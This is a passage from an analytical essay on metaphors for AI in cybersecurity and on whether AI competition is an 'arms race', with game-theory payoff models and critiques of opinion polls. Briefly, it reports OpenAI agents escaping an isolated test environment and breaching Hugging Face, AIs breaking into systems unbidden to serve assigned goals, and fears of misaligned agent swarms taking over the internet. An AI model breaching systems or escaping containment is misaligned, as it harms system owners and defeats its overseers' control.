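| Inspector | The fault is real | Often, but some projects receive many false reports |
| Inspector | A repair follows | Sometimes, and often slowly |
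| Inspector | The report is no help to burglars | Not once the report or the patch is public |
| Inspector | A clean report means the building is safe | No, since a later model may find what this one missed |

The mismatch that probably matters most for policy is that a burglar breaks into one house, while a program has many copies. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* explains that a discovery by one AI can quickly protect everyone who uses the affected program, and that a patch permanently denies the flaw to attackers. Attackers also benefit from scale, because they can use one exploit against many targets. For the metaphor to fit, the burglar would need a key to every house with a certain make of lock, and a locksmith would need to be able to change all those locks overnight.

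People who think of security in terms of houses are likely to conclude that each company should pay for its own protection and bear the loss if it doesn't. They may miss the case for spending public money on the few people who maintain a program that everybody uses. In the toy model, the benefit of a fix depends on how widely people install it, which no single company can bring about by spending more on its own security.

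### Did the AI "hack" the system?

Caruana (2026), in *Stop saying AI hacked the system*, compares AI to a burglar to argue against alarming language. Caruana objects to news reports that AI tools had "gone rogue" and hacked a gym's website, the AI company Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare system, because such reports ignore the people who ran the vulnerable systems. Caruana writes that the AI "found an unlocked side window and climbed in" rather than smashing the locks.

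This is a fair point about emphasis, and it corrects the impression "hacked" may give that the AI created a weakness where none had been. But the window image is misleading too, because an owner can check every window before going to bed. By Caruana's own account, the AI in each case had found a previously undiscovered vulnerability, often one that nobody on the owner's staff could have been expected to know about. If the flaw was in software the owner bought, the owner may not have been able to fix it. The image also takes less attention off the intruder than Caruana hopes, since a person who climbs through an unlocked window is still a burglar.

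In the Hugging Face case, focusing on the owner's window or the intruder's motive also leaves out OpenAI's role. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. Carrier Management reports that the models were running without their usual safety restrictions because OpenAI had meant to keep them inside an isolated environment for security tests. Asking OpenAI why the isolation failed is more useful than asking what the intruder was after, which is the question the burglar metaphor prompts.

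In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) argues against the assumption of malice. He distinguishes people who use AI to break into systems from AIs that do so on their own, "not even maliciously", because the break-in happens to serve a goal that someone gave them. He defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted. The headlines Caruana dislikes are accurate by that definition, which implies nothing about intent, but newspaper readers may not use the word that way.

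Schneier replaces the burglar with characters from old stories. King Midas wished for the wrong thing, and the Golem of Prague kept guarding people beyond reason because nobody had limited what it could do. He also uses the genie, who grants a wish in a way the wisher regrets, but this choice is slightly awkward because he describes genies as capable of malicious pedantry, which reintroduces the bad motive. The golem is a better metaphor than the burglar for an agent that keeps pursuing its task, but it doesn't help explain patches.

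Criminals and governments do use AI to break into computers. The burglar's motive fits those cases well enough, as long as we attribute it to the person and treat the AI as one of their tools. But it would be a mistake to assume malice in every case, including accidents during testing.

### The inspector's unfinished work

People rarely call an AI system an inspector, but they often describe it as if it were one. For example, Anthropic offers open-source projects free "thorough, periodic security scans", much as a city might offer fire inspections. This is a concept-level metaphor at most, because "scan" is also the ordinary technical word.

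Human security researchers are in the same position. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), the researcher Yuval Elbar says he was frightened by what his team had managed to do, and adds, "But I'm the good guy." The team, from a company called Alt Security, had found dozens of flaws in software built on a standard that Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other systems. Elbar differed from a burglar in that his team reported the flaws it found. Fixes were available for the five flaws the team had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately still had no fix.

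An inspector's report is also supposed to be right. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Poireault writes that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Other projects may have done better, since Anthropic claims that 94.2 percent of its findings are true positives. VulnCheck doubts that figure because it is unclear how Anthropic treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. Either way, somebody has to check each of the inspector's reports, and that takes up the time of the person who does the repairs.

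A building usually has one owner, who receives the inspector's report, pays for the work and lives with the result. With software, a maintainer writes the patch, and thousands or millions of other people decide whether and when to install it. A reader who pictures one owner may assume that a flaw is harmless once the maintainer has patched it. This could be the most dangerous assumption the inspector metaphor encourages, because the people who can do something about the flaw are those who haven't installed the update.

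The delay matters because publication also helps attackers. Google's analysts told Greig that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches, announcements and sample exploits than to search for unknown flaws. KIberblick cites an observation by the security firm CrowdStrike that 88 percent of attacks on flaws with a published working demonstration began within 48 hours of the demonstration. The word "inspector" doesn't suggest this risk, because homeowners wouldn't expect an inspector to post reports where burglars can read them.

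Keeping every report private isn't obviously better. In late October curl began taking reports of low and medium severity in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them, and kept only the serious ones confidential. Over 90 percent of earlier submissions had fallen below the serious categories. Stenberg evidently judged that for small flaws the extra help mattered more than secrecy. How public a report should be depends on how bad the flaw is and how quickly people will fix it, and the picture of a discreet report to the owner leaves out both factors.

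Real inspectors can sometimes order repairs, but AI systems and most of the companies that run them have no such power. Governments can supply some of it. A directive that the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued in June requires federal agencies to fix the most urgent flaws within three days. The deadline depends partly on whether the system is reachable from the internet and whether attackers already use the flaw. This policy is meant to raise p, the share of fixes that people install. Neither metaphor readily brings such a policy to mind, because the burglar suggests locks and punishment and the inspector suggests more inspections.

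### Apocalypse, Pearl Harbor and the weather

Other comparisons for computer attacks are more alarming. Madgula (2026), in *100,000 Bugs And Counting*, calls the surge in flaws a "Patchpocalypse". Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) uses a similar word, but to calm people down. Trend Micro stresses that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved. But if the total doubles while the share halves, the number of critical flaws stays the same.

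The word "apocalypse" is misleading because it implies a single event after which nothing can be done. Most of these flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, so the record partly reflects people looking for them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) argues that more vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean more risk. The danger depends on which flaws attackers can reach and how fast people install the fixes, and people can change both.

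Leon Panetta, then the American defense secretary, used an older metaphor in a 2012 speech when he warned of a crippling attack, a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The comparison implies a foreign enemy, a surprise attack on a single day and a military response. Schneier and Raghavan instead forecast "a few years of constant hacks", with many attackers, no clear start and a remedy that consists largely of maintenance. Both could happen, since a hostile state could still do terrible damage by exploiting one unpatched flaw in a power grid. But officials who prepared only for a single large attack would usually be preparing for the wrong thing.

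The articles described earlier about the dangers of AI give only indirect evidence of how such phrases affect opinion, because they contained new facts as well as frightening language. The nearest parallel may be the link between battle metaphors and fatalism about cancer. If "vulnpocalypse" works in the same way, some people will wrongly decide that updating their software is pointless. Researchers testing the effect of "cyber Pearl Harbor" would need to ask people factual questions, such as how common such attacks are, as well as whether they support retaliation.

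Hulick (2026), in *How big a cybersecurity threat are the latest AI models, really?*, uses a milder image, the game of cat and mouse. Unlike the burglar or the inspector, it usefully includes both attackers and defenders. But it also suggests a chase that never ends, which hides the chance that defenders could permanently remove most of a program's flaws.

Help Net Security describes forecasters who used rain and floods to put the totals in perspective. The difference between rain and floods is much like the difference between recorded and exploited flaws, since heavy rain causes a flood only where the water cannot drain away. Patching would then be the drains. The comparison breaks down because attackers, unlike rain, look for the systems that are most poorly patched.

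### The predicted errors are untested

No published experiment appears to have compared the burglar and inspector metaphors. The errors suggested by the table are therefore predictions, and they could be wrong, as the prediction about reservoirs and batteries was.

People may already know too much about software for the metaphor to matter here. Anyone with a phone has seen the same update arrive for everybody at once, and may never assume that a software flaw affects only one "house". People are probably less familiar with what happens after a patch comes out.

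Many people may not know that the danger to an unpatched machine can rise on the day the fix is published, and either comparison could mislead them most on this point.

A test would give three groups the same account of an AI model that finds software flaws. One version would liken the model to a burglar and another to an inspector, and the third would make no comparison. Everyone would then answer questions that have right answers:

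- Does a fix protect people who have not installed it? (No.)
- Do attackers exploit most recorded flaws, about half or very few? (Very few.)
- Can an AI system break into a computer when nobody intended it to? (Yes.)

The burglar group will probably do worst on the last question and the inspector group on the first. Researchers should also ask how confident participants are in their answers, to measure calibration.

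If metaphors affect beliefs about AI as strongly as the 2019 meta-analysis found for word-level political metaphors, such an experiment would need only about 215 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

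## Is "arms race" an accurate name for competition in AI?

"Arms race" describes competition among the companies and governments that build AI systems, whereas the burglar and the inspector are metaphors for a system itself. The term is easier to check than most metaphors because scholars of international relations have defined it.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Two or more countries must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic politics. They must also be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25. Spending doubles in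 about 14 years at 5 percent growth and in about three years at 25 percent.

Other scholars set different thresholds, or none. Competition in AI counts as an arms race here if it meets four conditions: the rivals are comparable, they are building weapons, each side builds up in response to the other, and each cares more about being ahead than about how much it has.

### Three competitions with one name

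People use "arms race" for at least three competitions: armed forces competing to adopt AI, companies competing to sell it, and both companies and governments competing to get systems far more capable than today's.

| Condition | Armed forces adopting AI | Companies selling AI | Building far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable rivals | Yes, the United States and China | Yes, though many are from the same country | Yes, both companies and countries |
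| Weapons | Some of it | Mostly not | Not by design, but it could bring military power |
| Each side responds to the other | Yes, but spending is small | Yes, to each other's products | Yes |
| Being ahead is the aim | Largely | Partly, since several companies can profit | Disputed |

Military AI comes closest to the definition of an arms race, but spending on it is too low to qualify. Scharre cites an estimate that American defence spending on AI research and development was $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Department of Defense's budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and argued that the real contest is over whose armed forces can adapt their organisations to use AI.

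Wallace's definition concerns growth, and AI's share of military spending is too small to make the total grow quickly. If the Department of Defense had doubled its AI spending in a single year, its total budget would have risen by only 0.7 percent. But spending on AI could itself be growing quickly, which matters if we also count arms races in one kind of weapon, like the one between Britain and Germany in warships before the First World War. We would then need to know how fast military AI spending is growing on both sides, and AI is much harder to count than ships.

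Most investment in AI is private, and little of it goes into weapons. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading companies seek profit, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. A company that falls behind loses customers but faces no military threat from its rivals.

The competition to build far more capable systems is harder to classify. Some Americans want to race because they expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies as what drives the competition. If they are right, the winner's system would matter more than any weapon, even though its makers did not design it as one.

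### The case against the phrase

Heather Roff, whom Scharre quotes, wrote in 2019 that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre agrees, first because AI is not a weapon. It resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a missile, and its largest benefits may come from higher productivity and better health care. Medical discoveries, unlike missiles, can readily benefit other countries.

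Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that competition in AI is not a race because it has no finish line. The space race, by contrast, effectively ended with the Moon landing. A lead in AI is also hard to keep because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, competitors knew where to direct their efforts. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

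This is a better objection to "race" than to "arms race". The competition to build warships had no finish line either, and a leader who pulls the rival along is typical of arms races, in which both sides can spend heavily without either getting ahead. Someone who remembers the history of arms races may therefore expect an expensive draw rather than the winner that "race" alone may suggest.

The best argument for a lasting lead is that an AI able to improve itself would compound its advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. They wrote that in May, and by September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That makes a lasting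 lead more plausible, though a rival would speed up too if its own systems reached the same stage soon afterwards.

Another objection is that talk of a race leads people to overrate the rival. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a 2018 review by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding of a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, argued that Lee had exaggerated China's strengths. For example, analysts had cited a $150 billion Chinese semiconductor fund as a sign of the country's edge, but the fund had invested only $12 billion in four years. The review also quoted a 2017 forecast by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google's parent company, that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and be better by 2025. In July 2026 Chinese models were still behind, though the gap was narrowing.

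Such mistakes have done harm before. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, an article by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns of "suboptimal arming", in which a country builds up its forces in a way that poorly suits its actual situation. The United States expanded its nuclear programme partly because it wrongly believed that first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union had pulled ahead.

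The phrase may also feed prejudice. American coverage often presents the contest as one between civilisations rather than governments, which makes cooperation look hopeless and can make Chinese Americans look like agents of a foreign power. Critics see a precedent in the panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s, when Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, was murdered amid anger about Japanese cars. They also point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions from 2018 to 2022. These cases show that fear of an Asian rival can harm people in the United States, but not how much the words "arms race" add to that fear. Chin died decades before the phrase became common in talk about AI.

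Scharre instead calls the situation a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less safe. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both armies then suffered from gas, and neither gained much from it. The term "security dilemma" conveys this danger without implying runaway spending.

### The case for the phrase

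Defenders of the term "arms race" can accept much of this criticism. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) agrees that AI is more like electricity than a weapon, but still forecasts many arms races, involving armed groups as well as countries.

Falling behind can also be very damaging. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890 output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia. China's share of the world's manufactured goods fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900.

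A critic could reply that these countries got ahead by building factories, and that a government wanting the same benefits from AI should spread it through the economy rather than try to outspend other countries on weapons. But economic strength also brought military strength, and just before the First World War European powers held more than four-fifths of the world's land.

Military competition could also take decisions away from people. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy defense secretary, asked what the United States should do if its rivals used fully automated weapons that decided faster than humans, even if they decided badly. Each side might automate more to keep up, until neither had much control over a war. Biologists use "arms race" for a similar pattern, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gains a lasting advantage. Scharre accepts that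 the phrase fits competition over military speed in this broader sense.

Defenders of the term may add that a rush leads people to skip safety tests. While developing the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the American military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows the effect of hurry in general. Ordinary commercial or bureaucratic pressure could also lead AI developers to skip tests.

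By Wallace's definition, "arms race" is wrong for commercial AI and unproven for military AI. It fits the competition in military speed better, and it may come to fit others if leaders act on it. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match its users'.

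### Two games

Whether each side has a reason to rush may matter more than whether spending has passed some threshold. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show whether they have such a reason. Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or to race, and we score the results for one of them.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
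| Prisoner's dilemma: we are careful | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: we race | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: we are careful | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: we race | 3 | 2 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, a developer always does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

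In an *assurance game*, the best result for each side is for both to be careful, so the right choice depends on trust. Let p be the probability that the rival is careful:

expected score from care = 4p

expected score from racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Care pays if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p has to be above 2/3.

The numbers in these tables are arbitrary, but each game could arise from a simple model of racing with low safety. Suppose the first developer to finish wins a prize worth 100, unless its system causes a disaster, in which case nobody wins. A careful developer has a 5 percent chance of disaster. Two developers who make the same choice are equally likely to finish first, but a developer who races has an 80 percent chance of finishing before a careful one.

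If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. A careful developer facing a racer can expect 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19. What racing earns depends on how dangerous it is:

| Chance of disaster for a racer | Racing against a careful rival (care earns 47.5) | Racing against a racer (care earns 19) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 40 | 25 | Assurance game |
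| 80% | 16 | 10 | Care always pays |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the danger exceeds about 41 percent. Above 62 percent, even a selfish developer should be careful whatever the rival does, and counting the harm a disaster does to everyone else would favour care even more. People who agree that the competition is fierce can therefore still disagree about whether racing makes sense, because they disagree about the danger.

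Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that competition in AI is not clearly an arms race because going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish competitor. The Trojans would have gained nothing by getting the wooden horse through the gates sooner. Grace accepts that it is fair to respond that the companies are racing, but their behaviour is evidence only of what they think is in their interest, and they could be wrong.

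### Can the metaphor make itself true?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) covers the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of an actual race. Arbel and Tokson suggest how such talk might lead to a race. If one country invests more because it believes it is in a race, its rival sees hostile intent and invests more too, which seems to confirm the first country's belief.

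In the assurance game, a small change in belief might be enough to start a race. An official who puts p at 0.7 expects a payoff of 2.8 from care and 2.7 from racing, and so chooses care. Suppose that constant talk of an arms race lowers the official's estimate to 0.6. The expected payoffs are now 2.4 from care and 2.6 from racing, so the official races. The rival notices, lowers its own estimate and races as well. "Arms race" is now an accurate description, although neither the technology nor the rival's original intentions have changed.

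The example works because the official starts close to the threshold. An official who goes from 0.95 to 0.85 stays careful, and one who goes from 0.5 to 0.4 was already racing. In the 2019 meta-analysis, word-level political metaphors moved beliefs by about 0.27 standard deviations. If officials' estimates of p had a standard deviation of 0.2, an effect of that size would lower p by about 0.05, which is just enough to change the decision of an official who starts at 0.7 but not of one who starts at 0.75.

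In a prisoner's dilemma, lowering p makes no difference, because racing is better by one point whatever the rival does. The phrase "arms race" could still matter by changing what people think the prize is. If it convinces people that a lone racer in the assurance game would get 5 instead of 3, they will mistake the game for a prisoner's dilemma.

Scharre advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because they may encourage others to cut corners. This advice is sensible if p, the probability that a rival will take care, is high. But if p is actually 0.3, a government that trusts its rival and takes care has an expected payoff of only 1.2, compared with 2.3 from racing. Trusting a rival can therefore be a mistake too, and nobody has an independent measure of a rival's intentions to show whether trust or suspicion is justified.

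The phrase doesn't always encourage racing, either. In 2015 prominent AI and robotics researchers warned of "a global AI arms race" in an open letter about the dangers of autonomous weapons. For anyone who associates arms races with nuclear war, the words may be a reason to slow down. (How the public responds to them is a question for experiments.)

### Which game do AI companies think they are in?

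On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) reports that the signers wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown.

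*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes the signers as writing that each company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. But that pressure exists in both games, since being careful alone earns 0 in either. To tell the games apart, we need to know whether a company would still race if it were sure that its rivals were being careful, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

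Several leaders talk as if they would hold back. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, which implies that even the winner might not survive. Amodei argued in a September essay that companies must slow down, and warned that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. People who think racing is that dangerous are more likely to see an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma.

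However, calls for restraint are weak evidence here. In both games, each side does better when the other is careful, so even a company that planned to race would have reason to make them. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Anthropic committed, without waiting for its rivals, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. That should make it easier for others to trust Anthropic, though it is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

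Critics suspect that the proposals serve the companies that made them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown favors the leader, and Amodei promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Slowing down may still be a good idea, since a policy can help both its author and everyone else, but these objections are a good reason not to let the leading company set the terms.

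Karpf also objects that monitoring won't work without penalties. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but governments can punish banks. How much penalties matter depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, monitoring alone changes nothing, but any fine worth more than one point makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, monitoring could be enough, because a company that can see its rivals being careful has no reason to race.

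The agreements so far rely mostly on trust. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further, calling for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation, which could add the penalties that voluntary agreements lack, at least within one country.

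No government can fine another in the same way. The arms-race comparison suggests treaties like those on nuclear weapons, but Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on China, and he welcomes a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline might raise each side's estimate of p. But Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a Chinese official who reads that could reasonably conclude that the Americans intend to race.

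## Does arms-race language change what the public wants?

American politicians often argue that a race with China leaves no room for strict rules on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. But arms-race language can also make people want to slow AI development, so finding out how the public responds takes experiments and polls.

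### Three messages about an arms race

The first well-known experiment on this subject is part of a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, showed everyone the same opening. It said that "leading analysts believe that an 'AI arms race' is beginning", with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. About a quarter of the participants read nothing more. The others read one of three continuations:

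- The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked government memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- The war-risks message warned that both countries might rush out military systems they could not control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that national competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
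- The common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or, with proper management, a force for good.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if America had to give up some of its advantages. Zhang and Dafoe scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

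The percentages below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. We can calculate the average scores from them by replacing each "don't know" with the overall average, following the rule in the Center's *Appendix A*.

| Message | Agree with investing | Average score | Agree with cooperating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 0.61 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.46 |
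| War risks | 46.1% | 0.45 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.60 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

### What fell by 27 percent?

Zhang and Dafoe report only one clear effect, which is that the war-risks message reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. It would be easy to take this to mean that more than a quarter of the supporters changed their minds. In fact the share of people who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. The 27 percent matches the relative fall in the average score:

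(0.613 − 0.446) ÷ 0.613 ≈ 0.27

A percentage change in this average doesn't mean much, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Zhang and Dafoe had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, and support would have fallen by less than 5 percent. The effect is about 0.15 standard deviations, which is small, though slightly larger than the average effect of political metaphors. The summary of their report says more fairly that the message "slightly decreases" support.

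Even this effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the weighted figures gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But three messages and two policies make six comparisons, and a standard correction for that would lower the threshold to about 0.008.

The common-humanity message is another reason for doubt. It contained an identical paragraph about catastrophic accidents but left support for investment almost unchanged. If that paragraph had changed people's minds, both messages should have changed support. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference, or perhaps the result was partly due to chance. The nationalist message argued for investment but did not increase support for it. People who read it were slightly less supportive than people who read no message, although chance could easily explain the gap.

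### Everyone read the metaphor

The experiment measured how people respond to different arguments about an arms race. It can't isolate the effect of the phrase "arms race" because every participant read it, including those in the control group, and both policy statements repeated it. If the phrase made everyone more hawkish or more frightened, all four groups would have shifted together, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect.

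The same survey tested the effect of single words, though not these ones. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, and the choice of term made no detectable difference to the answers.

People who favoured one policy were hardly more likely to oppose the other, even though an arms race suggests a choice between building up and making peace. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean perfect opposition and 0 no relationship. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of only −0.12 among people who had read about the risks of war.

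Zhang and Dafoe add that 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. That figure looks too low, because nearly half of all participants supported investment. If the two answers were almost unrelated, about half of the people who favoured cooperation should have supported it too. The 29 percent is probably the share who supported both policies among everyone who gave an opinion on both. About 56 percent of those with an opinion supported each policy, so if the answers were almost unrelated, about 31 percent would have supported both. If this reading is right, more people saw no conflict between the two policies than Zhang and Dafoe suggest.

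### How much do Americans want to lead?

More recent polls include direct questions about American leadership in AI. In spring 2025, the research institute RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of that leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose at least 6. RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader, and 72 percent again chose at least 6.

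In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults a similar question, and 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, so most of the difference from the earlier 72 percent seems to come from which answers each organisation counted as important.

RAND concludes that the public appears to agree that winning the AI race "should be a top national priority". Its survey questions can't support that conclusion, because respondents didn't have to rank leadership in AI against anything else and could give both it and affordable housing 10 out of 10.

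A 2026 poll has a similar weakness, though its sponsor, a coalition of creative organisations called the Human Artistry Campaign, wants restrictions on AI. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more respondents supported guardrails than said leading China matters. That comparison doesn't show which goal people would give up if they had to choose.

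### When people have to choose

Other pollsters have made people choose between speed and caution. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for slower and more careful development, polled 1,040 Americans and shared the results with TIME. A month earlier the polling company Public First had published a national survey, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024). Its foreword, by the head of the Center for Data Innovation, argues that America must stay at the frontier. Gallup asked its own version of the question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports the results.

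| Source | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving "as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans prefer caution |
| Dupont and colleagues | Responsible development, even if it means slowing down and "letting other countries like China take the lead" | Rapid development "to ensure it has the world's most powerful systems" | 35% caution, 43% speed |
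| Vigers and Lall | Keeping rules for safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | Developing AI as quickly as possible, even if it means fewer such rules | 80% caution, 9% speed |

The options differ so much that the percentages are hardly comparable. In AIPI's question, the cautious option protects the country from its enemies, so even someone who cares only about beating China might choose it. In Public First's question, the cautious option gives China the lead, and the fast option has no stated danger. Gallup's question is the fairest of the three because each option has a stated drawback, but the drawbacks don't include the United States losing its lead, which opponents of regulation warn about.

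The sponsors' interests explain only part of this. A think tank devoted to competitiveness helped pay for the poll with the largest majority for safety rules.

A newer poll, conducted by Change Research in April 2026 with 2,702 registered voters, does mention that stricter regulation might give China the lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still wanted stricter regulation, and that more Republicans favoured it than opposed it. This is the opposite of Public First's result. Opinion may have changed in the two years between the polls, as AI became far more capable. The wording may also matter, because losing the lead is only a possibility in Change Research's question but something America would allow to happen in Public First's.

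### What happens when a pollster brings up China

The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. It then asked the same people to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and repeated the question. Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent, and support for allowing rapid development rose from 19 to 33 percent.

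If opinions follow a bell curve, a fall from 66 to 50 percent is a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of Zhang and Dafoe's war-risks message. So the mention of China may matter a lot. But the poll had no control group that answered the question twice without hearing about China, and people who are asked the same question again may assume the pollster expects a different answer. Respondents also heard only one side. A fairer test would have added the risks of rushing, or at least told some people about those risks instead.

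If the shift is real, an argument causes it. Telling people that "China might take the lead" gives them a reason to worry, one that a poll about American AI rules would not otherwise mention. A pollster could make the same point without using the word "race".

Adding an option to a poll question can also change the answer a lot. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 57 percent of voters supported banning local data centres, but only 38 percent did once they could choose standards instead. Polls that offer only speed or caution may miss a similar middle position. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME in 2024 that people overwhelmingly wanted a "third way" between stopping AI and giving the industry free rein.

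### Why people can want both

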